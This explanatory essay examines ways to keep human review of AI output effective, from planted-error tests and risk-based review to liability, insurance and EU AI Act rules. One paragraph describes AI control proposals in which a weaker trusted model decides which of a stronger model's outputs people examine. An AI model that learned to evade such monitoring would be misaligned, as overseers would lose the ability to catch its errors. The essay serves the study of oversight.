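Simply requiring approval takes less effort, but people can approve without checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with an AI tool for reviewing research literature. The tool paused at certain points until the user approved its work. Even so, 35% of participants gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether they trusted its summaries without further checking. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more, but only weakly. The study measured stated trust,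 not whether anyone skipped a check, so it shows only that many people are still willing to skip one when approval is compulsory.

### Highlighting likely errors

Software can also point readers to suspicious passages. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. In it, 140 Accenture research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries using ChatGPT output. One group saw highlights on correct passages, possible errors and omissions. A second group saw highlights only on possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none.

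People with the fullest highlighting found more errors and omissions than people with no highlighting, but took longer. Highlighting only the problems seemed to balance accuracy and speed best. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives no figures for accuracy or time, so readers can't tell from his account whether the improvement was worth the delay.

The highlights came from a hypothetical tool, and a real one would miss some errors. Suppose a report contains ten errors and a careful reader would normally find four. A reader who trusts everything the tool doesn't highlight will find six errors if it highlights six, but only three if it highlights three, which is one fewer than without the tool. Marking passages as correct could make this worse, because it gives readers a reason to skip them.

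The three groups said they were about equally aware of the types of errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people still overestimated their ability to spot errors. A simpler explanation is that the highlights marked particular errors without teaching people much about errors in general. If so, employers would have to keep the highlighting on.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

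Airport X-ray machines can insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags, then show screeners whether they spotted them. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice or feedback. Rarity also makes people more likely to miss targets. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in Nature in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

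An employer could plant errors in AI output in the same way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests doing this for AI-produced research by adding a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test to analyses that experts have verified. Repeating the exercise would show whether reviewers were getting worse at finding such errors. Ordinary work records can't show this because they omit the errors that everyone missed.

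Planting errors in an AI system's output can reveal poor oversight. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct assessment.

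False alarms add to the work of review. If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 outputs, reviewers like these would catch 22 of the 50 errors and raise 95 false alarms. Someone would have to look into 117 objections to correct 22 errors.

A company can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors and, in the same batch, 12 real ones. If real errors are as likely to be caught as planted ones, the reviewers caught 40% of them, so there were about 30 and they missed about 18. But if real errors are only half as likely to be caught, there were about 60 and they missed about 48. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that such tests measure only how well people detect the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

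Planting errors can also make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. In the worked example based on Huang and colleagues' model, a worker with a 95% accurate AI does best to check nothing, because checking is worthwhile only when more than 6.25% of outputs are wrong. Planting errors in just over 1.3% of outputs would raise the error rate above that threshold. With errors planted in about 5% of outputs, the worker does best to put in enough effort to catch 21% of errors, both real and planted. This works only if the worker can't tell which errors are planted and loses as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

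Reviewing would take only a little more time, but someone also has to invent realistic errors and remove any that reviewers miss. A planted mistake left in a payment instruction, for example, could cause a real loss. Feedback seems to be an important part of the remedy, since the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after learning which ones they had missed.

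Airports also rotate screeners, commonly moving them off the X-ray monitor after about 20 minutes, because attention to rare events declines during a long watch. Rotation should help people who review AI output when they are tired, but it would do less for those who have come to believe that the AI is always right, because they would take that belief to the next task. New reviewers also need time to learn the work. If that takes an hour, weekly rotation takes 2.5% of a 40-hour week and daily rotation takes 12.5%. An employer could test whether rotation is worth the time by planting similar errors for rotated and unrotated reviewers and comparing how many each group catches.

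### Reserving review for high-stakes work

Checking only what matters most is an obvious way to save time, and many companies do it. Lane Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports on a July 2026 survey of 518 US executives for the automation company Zapier:

| Company's approach to AI actions | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| People step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
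| People approve most actions | 29% |
| People approve every action they feasibly can | 26% |
| No human approval | 15% |

All of these executives worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy, so the figures may overstate oversight elsewhere. Zapier also sells software for human approval. *Bounded Autonomy*, research by the software marketplace G2, found a higher figure for one type of rule: 77% kept AI in an assisting role for sensitive work and required human approval.

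These rules depend on sorting tasks correctly. Suppose a company recognises 80% of its high-stakes tasks as such, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors in those tasks. They will catch 48% of the errors in all its high-stakes work. Reviewers who catch 90% would raise this to 72%, but even perfect reviewers couldn't get past 80%, because they never see the other tasks.

Sorting is hard because a task's stakes can depend on what happens later. A summary of a customer's phone call may be routine when it is written but become important if the customer sues. Small risks also add up over many cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented information in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer could read dozens of cases without finding anything wrong, but 10,000 cases would include about 147 with invented information.

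In Zapier's survey, 52% of executives said their companies considered whether an action could be undone when deciding if it needed approval, and 49% said they considered its monetary value or business impact. Both criteria are easier to judge than an action's general importance. But reversibility is a misleading guide when errors go unnoticed. A company can correct a customer's address at any time, but only if it discovers that the address is wrong.

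Executives' willingness to let AI act alone depended only loosely on the stakes. Most (79%) would let it update a customer record without telling them, and 60% would let it approve spending of up to $1,000. Lane Gillespie concludes that most executives want a person involved when AI touches the budget, but most did not require this for small sums. Gillespie also claims that companies that approve everything get no better output than those that review only high-stakes work. The survey can't support that claim because it asked executives for their views and experiences and did not measure the quality of output.

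Staff may not follow the rules either. In another Zapier survey, of 548 executives at companies with at least 500 employees, nearly four in five said that employees worked around AI rules to get things done faster. If a task is reviewed only when an employee labels it "high-stakes", the employee has a reason not to label it, because review would slow the work down.

Clear rules for checking AI output seem to go with better results. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. The 92 whose organisations profited most from AI were more likely than the rest to say they had worked out when a person should check its output. Well-run companies may be more likely both to set such rules and to profit from AI, so this doesn't show that the rules caused the profits.

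An AI can do the sorting instead. In some proposals for controlling advanced AI, a weaker but more trusted model selects which of a stronger model's outputs people should examine. Reviewers then depend on the weaker model to flag suspicious ones. Planting errors among all the outputs, not only those sent for review, would test the sorting as well as the reviewers.

### Showing buyers which systems are good

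If buyers can tell good AI systems from bad ones, sellers have more reason to make good ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in a simulated market. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and always learned whether the answer was right.

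The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad and what participants could see. Some participants saw no information about a system's quality, and others saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a weak product can do well on a benchmark. Choosing a high-scoring system was therefore safe only when bad systems were rare. The last column of the table compares participants who saw scores with those who saw no information.

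| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is bad | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Scores helped people avoid bad systems, but they had no clear effect on how often people delegated. With or without scores, people didn't adjust enough to the quality of the market. They delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad and 33% when nine were. In the worst market, even a high-scoring system was right only about a third of the time on average, so most people would have done better by answering on their own.

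Erlei and colleagues write that people given scores chose bad systems 55 percentage points too often in the worst market. That figure can't be right if the comparison is with someone who sensibly picks among the high-scoring systems, because that person would choose a bad system 75% of the time, and nobody could exceed that by more than 25 points. People seem to have used the scores better than Erlei and colleagues suggest, and their main mistake was delegating at all.

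The remaining 30 of the 330 participants faced the worst market with full information, so they could know for certain which one system was good. They gave it only 57.7% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time and the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time unaided. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used it, but still about three more in every ten than people who saw no information about the systems. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. The group was small, and a wrong answer cost each person only a few pence, so people buying AI for serious work might respond differently.

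The results suggest that accuracy scores can take business from bad products without making the market bigger. But the experiment fixed prices and quality, so it can't show whether sellers would respond by improving their products. Evidence from other markets suggests that they might, but that they might also cheat. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that displaying hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and brought more customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health-care providers also influenced patients' choices, but led some providers to select patients who would make their results look good. An AI developer could similarly improve its product only on the tasks that count towards its score.

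### Liability and insurance

Liability makes sellers pay for the harm their errors cause, so it can give them a reason to prevent errors that customers would tolerate. It can also give users a reason to check, as when courts fine lawyers for invented citations. In Tsoy's model, firms spend more on safety when accidents cost them more. But someone has to discover the error and prove who caused it. If victims can prove only one error in ten, a $1 million penalty deters a seller about as much as a $100,000 penalty that is sure to be imposed. Errors that go unnoticed therefore weaken liability as well as customers' threats to leave.

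In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as those from a badly summarised contract.

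Companies can also accept liability voluntarily to show that they check their AI's work. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses professional firms that use AI and promise to compensate clients for its mistakes. Suppose the AI fails on 5% of jobs and clients can prove half of the failures that reach them. A careful firm catches 80% of failures, and a careless one catches 20%. If both promise $100,000 per proven failure, the promise costs the careful firm an average of $500 a job and the careless one $2,000. If clients will pay $1,000 extra per job for the guarantee, only the careful firm can afford to offer it.

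Insurance can destroy this signal. If an insurer covers both firms in full without checking how they work, it might charge each of them the average, $1,250 a job. The guarantee then costs both firms the same, so clients can't tell from it which one is careful. An insurer that audits firms' training records and staffing can charge the careless firm more. Bauer's model can be applied to a firm with $1 million of its own and $9 million of insurance cover. If the insurer never audits, the cover doesn't widen the range of contracts over which the firm can prove its quality. If audits reveal the firm's quality half the time, and the insurer adds no profit margin, the range is 5.5 times as wide as with the $1 million alone.

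Bauer doesn't test this theory on real insurers, but it helps in judging the changes now under way. Bauer reports that insurers introduced AI liability policies with limits in the tens of millions during 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Firms without cover bear their own losses, so they have a strong reason to be careful, but a small firm may lack the money to compensate its clients. The new policies protect clients better, but they encourage checking only if insurers look at how firms check.

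### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires sellers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Buyers may have to carry out some of the measures. Article 14, which contains this duty, doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also known as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it in July 2026:

- For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
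- For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to the wording of the human oversight duty. A seller must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The seller must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

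Awareness is a weak requirement because a seller might try to satisfy it with a warning on the screen, and Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on sellers fits the problem poorly, because automation bias also depends on the workplace. For example, a seller can't prevent a buyer from giving one reviewer 500 cases a day.

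Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although countries can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Two independent reviewers who each catch 44% of errors would together catch 69%, but if the second relies on the first, the second could add almost nothing. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent precedents nor the trial judge caught them. The judge's order relied on them, and an appeal court threw it out.

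The 2026 changes also affect which systems the duty covers. Systems already on the market when the duty starts to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, and whether a system is excluded depends on the purpose its seller states. The Act therefore has the same weakness as company rules that reserve review for high-stakes work, because a system put in the wrong category is not subject to the duty.

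Certification could make the duty more demanding. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, and sellers who follow the official ones will be presumed to comply. A standard could require just a written oversight plan, or it could require evidence that reviewers catch planted errors. Buyers would need that evidence to know whether the oversight works.

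### Testing AI against the existing standard

Swedish researchers held AI to a much higher standard in breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the existing standard practice. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

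In a screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The share of cancers missed was about a quarter lower with AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so better detection didn't require more checking time in this case.

The trial could also count many of the silent errors. Some cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next screening, for example when a woman notices a lump. These "interval cancers" were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides good evidence that using AI didn't increase interval cancers much, and weaker evidence that it reduced them.

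The gain in detection came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published percentages imply that the AI group had about 118 cancers for every 100 in the comparison group. Radiologists found about 95 of those 118 at screening and missed 23, compared with about 74 found and 26 missed in the comparison group. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared years later otherwise. Others might never have harmed the women, who would then have had treatment they didn't need.

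A health service that insists on a trial like this affects sellers as well as radiologists, because a fluent demonstration or a good benchmark score isn't enough to win the contract. Few buyers could run the same test, which needed tens of thousands of patients and years of follow-up. A company choosing software to summarise contracts also has no equivalent of an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, to reveal what its reviewers missed.

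Even this trial can't show whether radiologists will still read as carefully after ten years with AI, or whether a later version of the software will perform as well. Screening programmes can find out by continuing to count interval cancers after they adopt AI.
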